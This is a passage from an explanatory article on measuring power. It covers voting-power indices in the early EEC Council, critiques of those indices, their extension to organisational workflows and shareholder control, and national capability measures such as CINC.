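That may seem low for a state with a veto because the Banzhaf measure averages (as a harmonic mean) two powers that the American sociologist James Coleman separated in 1971, the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it. Luxembourg could have stopped any proposal that passed unanimously, so its power to prevent action is 1. In only one of the 63 patterns in which a proposal fails could Luxembourg have made it pass by changing its vote, so its power to initiate action is 1/63. Coleman also objected that legislatures seldom have a prize to divide, since a bill has its own consequences and the winners cannot share them out as they like. That seems right for most of what the Council did, so the Banzhaf measure is usually the better guide to it.

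### A smaller share of the votes, and more power

In 1973 the United Kingdom, Denmark and Ireland joined, and the member states changed the voting weights. The four largest states had ten votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium five, Denmark and Ireland three, and Luxembourg two. A proposal needed 41 of the 58 votes to pass.

Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, but its power rose. It was now pivotal if the other states in favour had 39 or 40 votes. No combination of states makes 39, but five combinations make 40: all four large states, or any three of them with both the Netherlands and Belgium. The eight other states can vote in 256 ways, so Luxembourg's Banzhaf measure was 5/256, or about 0.02. Its Shapley–Shubik index was 1/105, or about 0.01. France's Banzhaf measure fell from 0.313 to 0.207.

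When Greece joined in 1981, Luxembourg's share of the votes fell again, but its Banzhaf measure rose to 0.051, the same as that of Denmark and Ireland, which had three votes each. When Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, Luxembourg's measure dropped back to 0.02. Felsenthal and Machover attribute Luxembourg's gains mostly to blunders in allocating the weights.

The power gained from an extra vote can be just as erratic. If the founders had given Luxembourg a second vote in 1958 and kept the quota at 12, its Banzhaf measure would have risen from 0 to 6/32, the same as Belgium's, but a third vote would have added nothing.

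### Getting one's way without power

Although Luxembourg had no power under the original rule, it could still expect to get its way half the time. If all six states voted by tossing coins, the result would match France's vote in 42 of the 64 possible patterns, Belgium's in 38 and Luxembourg's in 32. These figures follow from a simple identity:

chance of getting one's way = (1 + Banzhaf measure) / 2

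A state always gets the result it wants when it is pivotal. Otherwise the other states' votes decide the result, and a state that is equally likely to want either result will agree with it half the time. France therefore gets the result it wants with probability 10/32 + ½ × 22/32 = 21/32.

The political theorist Brian Barry drew the distinction behind this identity in a 1980 article asking whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) quotes his definitions of *luck*, the probability of getting what you want without trying, and *decisiveness*, how much that probability increases if you try. Suppose a clerk cast France's vote by tossing a coin. France would still like the result half the time, so its luck is 16/32. Voting for what it wants raises the chance to 21/32, so its decisiveness is 5/32. This is half the Banzhaf measure because the coin would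 have matched France's preference half the time anyway. Luxembourg had the same luck as France but no decisiveness. For Barry, an actor's power depends on how much opposition it could overcome, so it depends on what would happen if others wanted something different, as well as on what happens in the actual case.

Luxembourg's luck is one half only because the coins are independent. If Luxembourg always wanted what France wanted, it would get its way in 21/32 of cases, as often as France, and still have no power. Barry's distinction between luck and power also applies outside voting. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica, not more powerful.

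Dowding built on this idea with what he called systematic luck. In a capitalist democracy, he argued, business owners often get what they want without acting, because governments that want to be re-elected have to keep the economy capitalist. Lukes and Haglund object that governments behave this way because their chances of re-election depend on how business owners ordinarily run their businesses. They think it is misleading to call such a lasting advantage luck, since it depends on institutions that differ from country to country and that people could change.

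Dowding's test is whether a group could respond effectively if someone challenged its interests. Business owners who could move their investments abroad would pass, even if they had never needed to. Luxembourg would fail under the twelve-vote rule, because its vote would not help it if the other five states turned against it.

### What the twelve-vote rule leaves out

Luxembourg had some voting power in the Council, contrary to the usual account. Mayer (2018) points out in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* that twelve votes were enough only when the treaty required the Council to act on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. Other decisions by weighted vote also needed the support of at least four states. Germany, France and Italy together had 12 votes but were one state short, and Luxembourg could be the fourth. This was the only case in which its vote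 was decisive, and it gave Luxembourg a Banzhaf measure of 1/32 and a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/60.

Luxembourg had been building an economic union with Belgium and the Netherlands since the 1940s, so Mayer calculated what would happen if the three decided their position by majority vote and then cast their five Council votes together. Luxembourg would be pivotal within the bloc half the time, and the bloc would be pivotal in the Council in three of the eight ways the other members could vote. Luxembourg's Banzhaf measure would then be ½ × 3/8 = 6/32.

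Under this arrangement, Belgium and the Netherlands stay at 6/32 and the large states rise from 10/32 to 12/32, so no state loses influence by this measure. On the Shapley–Shubik index, however, Belgium and the Netherlands each fall from 0.15 to 0.10, because the three partners now share equally the 0.30 that those two used to have. A Belgian minister should therefore welcome the bloc if the Council is deciding whether to pass regulations, but may regret it if the Council is dividing a fund.

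Other sources of influence have even less to do with the voting rule. In 1965 France began boycotting the Council. Pierre Werner, Luxembourg's prime minister, had an influence on the outcome that no count of votes would have predicted. He chaired the meetings that ended the crisis and proposed the compromise that gave each state an informal veto over matters of vital national interest.

### Is every pattern of votes equally likely?

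Both measures leave out what the voters want, and the Banzhaf measure treats every pattern of votes as equally likely. Felsenthal and Machover admit that ministers do not vote at random. They argue that an a priori measure is for judging a constitution, which should not depend on who happens to be in office. They compare equal a priori power to equality before the law, which gives people the same rights without making them equally successful. Governments and the issues before them also change, so nobody designing a voting rule can know which states will be allies in twenty years.

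In today's Council, a proposal needs the support of a minimum number of states that also represent a minimum share of the population. *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* (2026) reports that changing these minimums could raise the proportion of possible coalitions able to pass a proposal from 13.2% to 20.8%, without changing any country's Shapley–Shubik index by more than 3.5% of its value. Measuring power can therefore help reformers find ways to make decisions easier without much changing the balance between countries.

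The case against equal likelihood is strongest when the voters are citizens. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the assumption on election results in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. If citizens vote by tossing coins, percentage margins shrink with the square root of the number of voters, so a state with four times as many voters should have margins half as wide. In American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, margins shrank only with the 0.16th power of the number of voters, so four times as many voters meant margins only about 20% narrower. Margins in elections to American legislatures and in national elections in Europe were also much closer to constant than to the square-root rule.

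This happens because a recession or a scandal moves many voters in the same direction, so their choices do not cancel out as coin tosses do. Removing national swings from the presidential results and shuffling congressional districts at random among the states changed the exponent to 0.494, almost exactly the 0.5 of a square root.

This affects how many votes each country should get. If citizens vote as if by tossing a coin, a citizen in a country with four times the population is half as likely to decide a national election, so giving that country twice as many votes in the Council makes citizens of both countries equally powerful. Penrose's followers therefore recommend giving countries votes in proportion to the square root of their population. On Gelman and colleagues' evidence, the citizen of the larger country is closer to a quarter as likely to decide the election, so that country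 should get about four times as many votes.

Luxembourg is not pivotal in any of the 32 patterns, so its chance of being pivotal is zero however likely each pattern is. The other states' figures do depend on how likely the patterns are. For example, if the Commission seldom makes a proposal that will fail, and each minister independently votes yes with probability 0.95, France is pivotal with probability 0.17 instead of 0.31, and Belgium with probability 0.13 instead of 0.19.

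*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports a laboratory experiment with a more favourable result. Participants held blocks of votes and bargained in online chat rooms, mostly by trading support on different issues. Two standard indices reflected the power of the blocks, while other indices and shares of the votes did not. This is compatible with Gelman and colleagues' results, because the experimenters tried to keep out the other political forces that make real elections differ from coin tosses.

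### How far the outcome responds to a player

The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis objected more broadly that the indices leave out preferences, strategies and most of the procedure. Napel and Widgrén (2003), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, accepted much of this but kept the idea of a player's marginal effect. They compare the actual outcome with a "shadow outcome", which would have happened if the player had acted differently or wanted something different. If the choices are yes and no and every pattern of votes is equally likely, the average difference is the Banzhaf measure. A different assumption about the probabilities gives the Shapley–Shubik index. The comparison also works when outcomes are a matter of degree and players act strategically.

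Suppose three members choose the level of a subsidy by majority vote, on a scale from 0 to 1, and their preferred levels are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The result is 0.5, because a majority opposes any move away from it. If the middle member's preference shifts slightly, the result shifts by the same amount, so that member's power is 1. Small shifts by the other two don't affect the result, so their power is 0. But a larger shift can affect it. If the member at 0.2 came to prefer 0.7, the result would be 0.7. Napel and Widgrén allow for measures based on small changes or large ones, so an analyst has to choose between them.

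In another of their examples, an agenda setter with no vote makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal to five voters. If fewer than four accept it, the policy stays at 0. A voter who prefers 0.3 will accept anything up to 0.6, which is as far from 0.3 as 0 is. Because the proposal can pass with one voter opposed, the second-lowest preference sets the limit. If that preference is 0.3 and the agenda setter prefers 0.8, the result is 0.6. Raising the second-lowest preference by 0.01 then raises the result by 0.02, while a small change in the agenda setter's preference has no effect. If the second-lowest preference is 0.5 instead, the result is 0.8, and only a change in the agenda setter's own preference affects it.

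If preferences are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, the agenda setter's power averages 0.625 and each voter's averages 0.15. An actor without a vote can therefore be about four times as powerful as any voter. The Commission was in a somewhat similar position because it drafted many of the proposals the Council considered, and perhaps Werner was too when he drafted a compromise that the others needed.

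Napel and Widgrén also criticised an earlier index for rewarding luck. It scored players by how close the results came, on average, to what they wanted. In a group of boys who vote on their leader's plans for the afternoon, the index would rank the leader's little brother, who has no say but wants much the same things as the leader, above the boys who vote.

The sensitivity approach addresses Garrett and Tsebelis's complaint, but it needs more assumptions. The figures of 0.625 and 0.15 depend on the exact procedure and on the assumption that preferences are evenly spread over the scale, which is no more realistic than assuming that ministers vote by tossing coins. Its advantage is that an analyst who knows the procedure and the actors' preferences can include them in the calculation.

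### Unanimous votes

All the measures so far have trouble with unanimous votes. Suppose five ministers with one vote each decide by majority, and all five vote yes. If one minister had voted no, the proposal would still have passed 4 to 1, so nobody was pivotal. Yet it passed because of their votes. Philosophers call such an outcome *overdetermined*, meaning that it had more than enough causes. The 1958 Council's unanimous decisions under the twelve-vote rule were also overdetermined, since even without France the others had 13 votes.

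*How to make a difference* (Beisbart and Bovens, 2009) offers a solution for cases in which some voters follow others. Suppose three voters, A, B and C, decide by majority, B always copies A, and all three vote no. If A had voted yes, B would have too, and the proposal would have passed by 2 to 1. If B's vote were held constant, the proposal would still have failed. Beisbart and Bovens therefore hold other votes constant only if they do not depend on A's, and they give A a power of 1 on this occasion.

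If B follows A nine times out of ten and C tosses a coin, A's power is 0.9 on average. With the other votes held constant, A's vote would be pivotal only half the time. The remaining 0.4 comes from A's influence on B. Felsenthal and Machover would count this influence as part of A's actual power, not the power the voting rule grants. As with the senators, it is better to report the 0.5 and the 0.4 separately.

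This solution doesn't help if the five ministers decided independently, because nobody would have followed a minister who switched. A defender of the Banzhaf measure can reply that it describes the power people have, not how they use it. Each minister is pivotal in 6 of the 16 patterns of the others' votes, so each has a power of 0.375, even when the vote is unanimous.

Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, think the mistake is in how 0.375 is calculated. The measure counts only the voting patterns in which a minister would be pivotal, as if the minister would have contributed nothing to a unanimous result. In *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, Abizadeh compares such a result to two assassins shooting a victim at the same moment. Neither shot was necessary, but each assassin helped to cause the death.

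The recursive measure gives partial credit to ministers who are not pivotal. If one randomly chosen supporter in the 5–0 vote switches sides, the vote becomes 4–1 and still nobody is pivotal. If a second randomly chosen supporter switches, it becomes 3–2 and each of the three remaining supporters is pivotal. A minister has a 3/5 chance of being among them, so each scores 3/5 for the unanimous vote. For a 3–0 vote the score is 2/3. A minister's power is the average score over all voting patterns, which for five ministers is 0.6. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) explains that this is an expected degree of efficacy rather than a probability of being decisive.

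The same method works for a unanimous vote in the 1958 Council. A switch by Luxembourg changes nothing, so suppose that one of the other five states switches at random. France is then pivotal unless it switched, so its score is 4/5. Belgium is pivotal only if one of the three large states (France, Germany and Italy) switched, because those three can pass the proposal without it, so its score is 3/5. Luxembourg's score is 0, as it is on the Banzhaf measure.

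One objection to partial credit is that only the group as a whole causes the result of an overdetermined vote. Abizadeh and Vetta borrow a reply from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, who finds it implausible that a group could cause something if none of its members helped cause it.

The reply is convincing about causes, but it doesn't show that the older measure is wrong for every purpose. The score of zero would mislead a historian deciding who shares responsibility for the decision, but it correctly predicts that a lobbyist who could change one vote would waste the effort on a minister in a 5–0 majority.

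Partial credit also matters when the same people always win. Suppose 80 of a chamber's 100 members always vote together and pass every bill they want by 80 to 20. No member is ever pivotal, so a measure based on pivotal votes gives all 100 members zero. The recursive measure gives each member of the majority 51/80, or about 0.64, for each bill, and each member of the minority zero. Abizadeh takes such differences to show that a permanent minority can have less voting power even when every vote has equal weight.

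### Workflows instead of votes

An agent can also be pivotal in procedures other than votes. *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures* (Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues, 2026) applies the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices to workflows, and is intended for organisations that assign some tasks to people and others to AI agents. A group of agents counts as winning if its members can together carry out every task needed to reach the goal. An agent is pivotal to a winning group if the group could not finish without it.

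Suppose a job splits into two branches that must both be complete before the job can end. Two agents can do the first branch, only a third agent can do the second, and any of them can do the rest. A winning group needs the third agent and at least one of the others. The Banzhaf measure is 3/4 for the third agent and 1/4 for each of the others. The Shapley–Shubik index is 2/3 for the third agent and 1/6 for each of the others.

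The indices can miss gradual differences. Suppose a workflow has three tasks in sequence, and all three agents can do the first two but only one can do the last. That agent gets an index of 1 and the others get 0. If only two agents can do the second task, the indices stay the same, because the agent who can do the last task can still do the whole job alone. Marino and colleagues therefore tried another index, which counts how often an agent's abilities are useful in the workflow and gives less weight to tasks that many others can do. It ranks the agent who can do two of the tasks above the one who can do only the first.

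They also modelled table football, in which the ball has to pass from defence to midfield to attack before anyone can score. The attackers had the most power under the voting indices, because only they can shoot. They had none under an index that counts how many later steps depend on a player, because no step follows a shot. All of these measures cover only what the agents are able to do, and leave out formal authority, such as a manager's right to reassign a task from one agent to another.

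## Shareholders who control companies with a minority of the shares

Most decisions at a company's meetings need more than half the votes cast, so the simplest legal test of control is whether anyone holds more than 50%. Dennis Leech (2002) studied large British companies in the mid-1980s in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*. At one, Associated Newspapers, the largest shareholder had 49.95% of the votes and the next largest had 2.6%. Nobody controlled the company by the 50% test, although the largest shareholder could win almost any vote with the support of a few other shareholders.

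Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who studied American corporations in the 1920s, looked for "working control", meaning control without a majority of the shares. They examined contests between rival groups for other shareholders' votes, and asked Wall Street brokers who was really in charge. They concluded that about 20% of the votes was usually enough, and sometimes less. The London Stock Exchange later set the threshold at 30%. But any fixed percentage ignores how the other shares are divided. A shareholder with 22% may dominate a company whose other shareholders all have tiny stakes, but not one in which somebody else also has 22%.

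### One large shareholder among many small ones

Suppose one shareholder holds a fraction w of the votes, less than half, and very many tiny shareholders hold the rest. Milnor and Shapley (1978), in *Values of Large Games II*, called such small voters an "ocean" to suggest that they have no order or cohesion.

For the Shapley–Shubik index, the shareholders join the yes side in random order. When the large shareholder's turn comes, some fraction u of the small ones have already joined, and u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Those who have joined hold u(1 − w) of the votes. The large shareholder is pivotal if they fall short of half without it and reach half with it:

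½ − w ≤ u(1 − w) < ½

The values of u that satisfy this condition form an interval of length w/(1 − w), so this length is the large shareholder's index. If the shareholder has 30% of the votes, u must lie between 0.2/0.7 = 0.286 and 0.5/0.7 = 0.714, so the index is 0.43. Shapiro and Shapley (1978), in *Values of Large Games, I*, proved a more general result for several large shareholders.

The Banzhaf measure is much higher. Suppose there are 100 small shareholders with 0.7% each, and each tosses a coin to decide how to vote. The shareholder with 30% loses only if at least 72 of the 100 vote the other way, which happens less than once in 100,000 votes.

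| Large shareholder's votes | Shapley–Shubik index | Gain in the index from one more percentage point of the votes | Banzhaf measure, with 100 equal small shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.012 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.021 | above 0.999 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.028 | above 0.999 |
| 49% | 0.96 | 0.039 | above 0.999 |
| 60% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On the Shapley–Shubik index, each additional vote adds more power than the last until the shareholder reaches 50%, and votes beyond a majority add none. A buyer who wants power should therefore be willing to pay more for each successive block of shares, and then stop at a majority. On the Banzhaf measure, nearly all the gains in power come early, so someone who already has 30% has almost no reason to buy more.

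### Do small shareholders vote independently?

The two results differ because the indices rest on different assumptions about how the small shareholders vote. Suppose each small shareholder votes yes with the same probability, p. The Banzhaf measure sets p at one half and treats the votes as independent, so a large number of small shareholders split almost evenly and the large shareholder decides the result. The Shapley–Shubik index is equivalent to treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Most of the small shareholders may then vote the same way, and a shareholder with 30% decides the result only if p is between 0.286 and 0.714.

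The result depends on the range assumed for p. If p could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the shareholder with 30% of the shares would decide 71% of votes. If p always stayed between 0.3 and 0.7, the shareholder would decide every vote.

The Banzhaf measure assumes that shareholders vote independently, as if each tossed a coin, which becomes harder to believe as their number grows. With a million small shareholders, someone with only 1% of the votes has a Banzhaf measure of nearly 1, because a million coin tosses almost never stray half a percentage point from an even split. Gelman and colleagues found that real electorates stray much further than that, and shareholders also read the same news and receive the same advice from management. Even Leech (1999), who prefers the Banzhaf index, questioned in *Minority Control* whether to use it with infinitely many tiny shareholders, after finding that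 it could give all the power to a shareholder with less than 6% of the votes.

The number of small shareholders affects the Shapley–Shubik index less than the normalised Banzhaf index, which divides each voter's Banzhaf measure by the total for all voters. In *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, Petróczy (2025) gave one voter 20% of the votes and divided the rest equally among small voters. The large voter's normalised Banzhaf index was 48% with 50 small voters, 74% with 100 and 99.9% with 300. Its Shapley–Shubik index stayed at about 25%.

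Low turnout narrows the gap between the indices. If small shareholders cast only half their votes, a shareholder with 30% of all votes has 46% of those cast, and its Shapley–Shubik index rises from 0.43 to 0.86.

### Testing the indices on British companies

Leech calculated both indices for 444 British companies without a majority shareholder. His data covered every holding above 0.25%. Since he didn't know how the remaining shares were divided, he made two extreme assumptions, that they had as few holders as possible and that they had infinitely many. The ranges below come from those two assumptions. The Banzhaf figures are normalised.

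| Company | Largest holding | Second largest | Shapley–Shubik index of the largest | Banzhaf index of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Life | 22.2% | 3.5% | 0.28 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Liberty | 22.6% | 22.6% | 0.25 | 0.20–0.23 |
| Securicor | 31.6% | 7.3% | 0.45 | 0.93–0.97 |
| Bulgin | 31.0% | 22.2% | 0.36 | 0.37–0.55 |
| Ropner | 41.0% | 6.0% | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The largest shareholders in Sun Life and Liberty had almost the same number of votes, but Liberty also had a second shareholder with an equal holding. The largest shareholder's Shapley–Shubik index is nearly the same in both companies, while its Banzhaf index is nearly 1 in Sun Life and about 0.2 in Liberty. A fixed 20% rule would have classed all 85 companies whose largest holding was between 20% and 30% as controlled, although the Banzhaf index in those companies ranged from 0.16 to 1.

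Leech rejected the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of shareholders' power because it is too low in companies that experts would consider controlled. Among the 19 companies where the largest holding was above 40%, the index exceeded 0.9 in only three or four, while the Banzhaf index exceeded 0.95 in 18.

The test judged the indices against the experts' rules of thumb, including the 20% and 30% lines, and Leech had no separate record of who controlled each company. If the experts exaggerated the power of large shareholders, the test favoured the wrong index. The comparison between Sun Life and Liberty is stronger evidence, because an equal rival should make a big difference whatever the right threshold is.

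Leech also limited his conclusion to decisions about what a company does. Sun Life's largest shareholder may have had 98% of the voting power, but it couldn't take 98% of the profits, assuming the law protected the other shareholders. This makes the Shapley–Shubik index less suitable here, since it is a forecast of how winners divide a prize.

### Control through a chain of companies

A shareholder can also control a company without owning any of its shares directly. Suppose a founder owns 51% of company A, A owns 51% of company B, and B owns 40% of company C. Small shareholders own the remaining shares, with 1% each, and each company has revenue of $1 billion.

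*The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011) used three models to estimate control from ownership. In the linear model, control equals the share owned. In the threshold model, a shareholder with more than 50% has full control and the others have none. In the relative model, a shareholder's control is its share squared, divided by the sum of all the shareholders' squared shares. If B owns 40% of C and 60 other shareholders own 1% each, B's control of C in the relative model is 0.40² / (0.40² + 60 × 0.01²) = 0.96. In all three models, control along a chain of ownership is the product of the control at each link.

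| Founder's control over | Linear | Threshold | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 1 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.26 | 1 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Revenue controlled | $0.87 billion | $2 billion | $2.87 billion |

The founder's economic stake in C is about 10%, and the founder's control of C in the linear model is the same. In the threshold model, the founder's control of C is zero because B is ten percentage points short of a majority. The relative model looks most realistic because no other shareholder has more than 1% of C. If one rival had 35% of C and 25 small shareholders had the rest, B's control in the relative model would fall to 0.56.

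Adding up control is harder when companies own shares in each other, because loops of ownership can cause the same control to be counted many times. Vitali and colleagues built an example with six firms worth one unit each. The uncorrected formula gave one firm control over 54 units, nine times the value of the whole network. They removed the loops that lead back to the firm itself, which reduced the figure to 3.7. They also corrected a second error, which could make an outsider with a tiny stake in one member of a closely connected group appear to control the whole group.

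### Who controlled the world's companies in 2007

Vitali and colleagues applied this method to the 2007 version of Orbis, a commercial database. They identified 43,060 transnational corporations, meaning companies that held at least 10% of the shares of companies in more than one country. They then traced owners upwards and subsidiaries downwards to build a network of 600,508 companies and shareholders with about a million ownership links.

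Ranked by how much of the corporations' revenue they controlled, the top 737 shareholders, or 0.6% of the total, held 80% of all control. Revenue itself was less concentrated, with the top 4.35% accounting for 80% of it.

The network had a core of 1,318 companies, each of which owned part of every other, directly or through a chain. Members of the core held about three quarters of one another's shares. The top holders included 147 transnational corporations from this core, most of them financial firms. Together, these 147 had 38% of all the control.

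| | Linear | Threshold | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders needed to reach 80% of control | 763 | 737 | 648 |
| Transnational corporations among them that were in the core | 151 | 147 | 122 |
| Those corporations' combined control | 39.5% | 38.4% | 37.3% |

Three quite different models gave very similar results, which is good evidence that ownership was highly concentrated. The similarity is much weaker evidence about who made decisions, because all three models start from the same list of owners.

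Barclays came first, with 4% of the total control, followed by the fund managers Capital Group and Fidelity. But some of the top 50 were custodians, which look after other people's shares. The Depository Trust Company, in 39th place, holds securities for banks and brokers. State Street, Bank of New York Mellon and Northern Trust, all in the top 25, also keep shares for clients. If a custodian has to vote as its clients instruct, those votes give it no power, and counting them as its own exaggerates the concentration of control.

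Vanguard, the index fund manager in eighth place, invests other people's money, but a fund manager can normally decide how to vote the shares. An index fund can't easily sell its shares in a company that is in its index, so it can't threaten to sell as other investors can, but it can still vote against the directors.

Many financial firms seldom vote against management. Vitali and colleagues cited research in which Fidelity supported only 33% of the governance proposals that management opposed, while the average for 11 other fund groups was above 60%. They argued that funds can also influence companies in private, and that the top holders are at least in a position to exert control. That is a fair argument if the ranking describes what the holders could do, because an actor can have power without using it. It does not justify saying that these firms ran the corporations or that the 147 acted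 together. Vitali and colleagues said that no study had demonstrated or ruled out such joint action.

The ranking also leaves out a company's power over its own business. Walmart had one of the highest revenues in the world, but its network control was zero because it owned no shares in other transnational corporations.

### Later measures of control in networks

*Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available measures into six families. Centrality measures describe an actor's position in the network. Game-theoretic measures give the chance that an actor's vote is pivotal. Concentration measures describe how unequally control is divided. Flow-based measures, including the one Vitali and colleagues used, trace control along chains of ownership. Optimisation measures identify the cheapest way to gain control, and hybrid measures combine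 pivotal votes with flows.

The hybrid Network Power Index addresses the problem of company C in the example above. A computer puts each company's shareholders in random order and gives control of the company to the pivotal one. It then traces that control up through the owners and repeats the process many times. B is the pivotal shareholder in C in 40 of every 61 orders, and the founder always controls A and B, so the founder has a 0.66 chance of controlling C without the index's discount for long chains. The corresponding figure is 0 in the threshold model and 0.93 in the relative model.

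More practically, an optimisation measure calculates how many more shares the founder would need to buy to control C. If control requires half the votes, the founder needs another 10% of the shares, since B already has 40%. This is far cheaper than buying half the company, although the calculation ignores takeover rules and any attempt by other shareholders to stop the purchase.

Abeltino and colleagues rate each method on how well it finds the ultimate controller and how well it captures intermediaries, such as A and B. They rate the Network Power Index excellent for ultimate controllers but only fair for intermediaries. Its successor, Network Power Flow, measures how much control passes through each company, and they rate it excellent for intermediaries. Only the threshold model of the 2011 measure treats minority shareholders as powerless, though they criticise the measure as a whole for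 this. Their ratings are judgements based on the literature, and they did not test the measures against cases where the real controller was known.

An older measure of concentration is the smallest fraction of shareholders who together hold a given share of control. Using it, Emiliano Brancaccio and colleagues found in 2018 that less than 2% of shareholders controlled more than 80% of the capital of the world's listed companies. This broadly agrees with the 2011 result, but the measure doesn't show which intermediaries the control passes through.

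### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Companies can also separate votes from capital by issuing several classes of shares with different rights. The 2026 prospectus of Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, sets out five classes. Class A, offered to public investors, carries one vote per share. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that three of the other classes carry no claim on the company's profits or assets. Class E gives employees other than the co-founders votes on limited matters. Founder LLC, whose members are seven of Anthropic's founders, owns the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to be independent of the company's investors and can elect and remove a majority of the board.

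The founders also own ordinary shares. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each has 3.2% of the Class A shares after the offering, which carry 1.6% of the total votes. The seven together therefore have about 22% of the Class A shares but about 61% of the votes, including Founder LLC's votes.

Even this understates their power over general matters. Founder LLC wins every such vote by itself, so its Banzhaf measure is 1. All the Class A shareholders together have 49.9% of the votes and a measure of zero, like Luxembourg under the twelve-vote rule. No one, including the founders, would gain voting power by buying more Class A shares.

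Founder LLC decides by majority, so any four of its seven members can determine how the special share is voted, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Those four could together hold as little as about 13% of the Class A shares. Each member is pivotal when the other six split three to three, which happens in 20 of the 64 possible voting patterns, so each has a Banzhaf measure of 0.31. Benjamin Mann, often described as another co-founder, is not a member and has no say over this share. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* notes that control of SpaceX, by contrast, is concentrated in Elon Musk alone.

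An ordinary majority shareholder can lose control when the company issues new shares. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Founder LLC doesn't face this risk, because new shares cannot dilute its votes, which don't depend on the founders' economic stake.

Anthropic's founders cannot choose most of the company's board. The trust can, although it generally has no vote on other shareholder matters. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the trust's power to choose most of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. A ranking by general votes would put Founder LLC first and the trust last, while a ranking by power to appoint directors would put the trust first. Their powers cover different decisions, so neither is the sole controller.

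The trust's power over management is indirect. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, but it can replace the directors who can. Its power over a dismissal therefore depends on how likely the directors are to follow its wishes and how easily it could find others who would.

### Seats, vetoes and contracts

Even in companies with one class of shares, a count of votes misses other sources of power. Leech gives the example of a founder's descendant with a tiny holding, whose influence comes from a seat on the board and the family's history. Large investors may also settle matters with management before a meeting, so that nothing controversial reaches a vote.

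A shareholder with a veto can have a very low Banzhaf measure, as each state did under the Council's unanimity rule. Suppose a merger needs 75% of the votes, and one shareholder has 30% while 100 others have 0.7% each. The large shareholder can block the merger alone. But if each of the others votes by coin toss, the merger almost always fails whatever the large shareholder does, so its Banzhaf measure is only about 0.002. Leech warns against mistaking a veto for control. The United States has enough votes in the International Monetary Fund to block decisions that need an 85% majority, but it needs other countries' votes to pass its own proposals.

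Contracts can give power to someone with no votes. A bank may lend to a company on condition that the bank approves any large acquisition, and a supplier may be able to withhold something the company cannot easily replace. If the company's chance of dropping a plan rises from 0.1 to 0.6 when a supplier threatens to end its contract, Dahl's measure of the supplier's power is the difference, 0.5.

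## Comparing the power of states

People who compare the power of states have usually counted resources, because there is no register of states' shares in world affairs and there are few votes to count outside bodies like the Council of Ministers. Eighteenth-century writers thought they could work out a state's power from its population, territory, wealth, armies and navies. In 1963 the American political scientist J. David Singer turned a version of this idea into a formula for the Correlates of War project, which collects data on wars since 1816. His Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, is still the most common measure of power in research on war.

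### An average of six world shares

CINC is the mean of a state's shares of the world total in six resources:

CINC = (total population + urban population + iron and steel production + energy consumption + military spending + military personnel) / 6

Suppose a state has 5% of the world's people, 6% of its urban population, 7% of its steel production, 18% of its energy consumption, 40% of its military spending and 8% of its military personnel (the figures are invented). The state's score is the average of these six shares, 0.84/6 = 0.14.

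The scores of all states add up to 1, so a state's score can fall while its resources grow, if other states' resources grow faster. It can also fall when a colony becomes independent, because the new state's people and factories then enter the world total.

With a plain average, any resource can also replace any other. If the state above disbanded its armed forces and lost its 8% share of the world's military personnel, another eight percentage points of the world's steel would restore its score. The quality of the data also varies. About 95% of the energy figures come from identifiable sources, but only 44% of the steel figures do, and the military figures have no quality codes.

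Some of the 2007 scores are surprising. North Korea ranks above Canada, while Israel ranks below Bangladesh, Myanmar and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. China has the highest score at 0.199, compared with 0.142 for the United States.

### Why the order of China and the United States depends on the index

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published the Asia Power Index since 2018. The 2025 index ranks the United States first, with a score of 80.5 out of 100, compared with 73.7 for China.

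| State | CINC, 2007 | Asia Power Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.142 | 80.5 |
| China | 0.199 | 73.7 |
| India | 0.073 | 40.0 |
| Japan | 0.043 | 38.8 |
| Russia | 0.039 | 32.1 |
| Australia | 0.008 | 31.8 |
| Singapore | 0.003 | 26.8 |
| Indonesia | 0.014 | 22.5 |

The different dates don't explain the reversal. China's economy grew much faster than America's between 2007 and 2025, so the later index should favour China if anything.

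The choice of indicators explains much of China's lead over the United States in the average of all six shares. In 2007 China produced about 36% of the world's steel and had about 20% of its people, while the United States produced about 7% of the steel and had 4.5% of the people. Without steel, the average of the other five shares is 0.17 for China and 0.16 for the United States. Without steel or total population, the United States leads by 0.18 to 0.16. Steel production was a reasonable guide to a country's capacity to make weapons in 1914, but it is a much poorer one now that weapons depend heavily on electronics.

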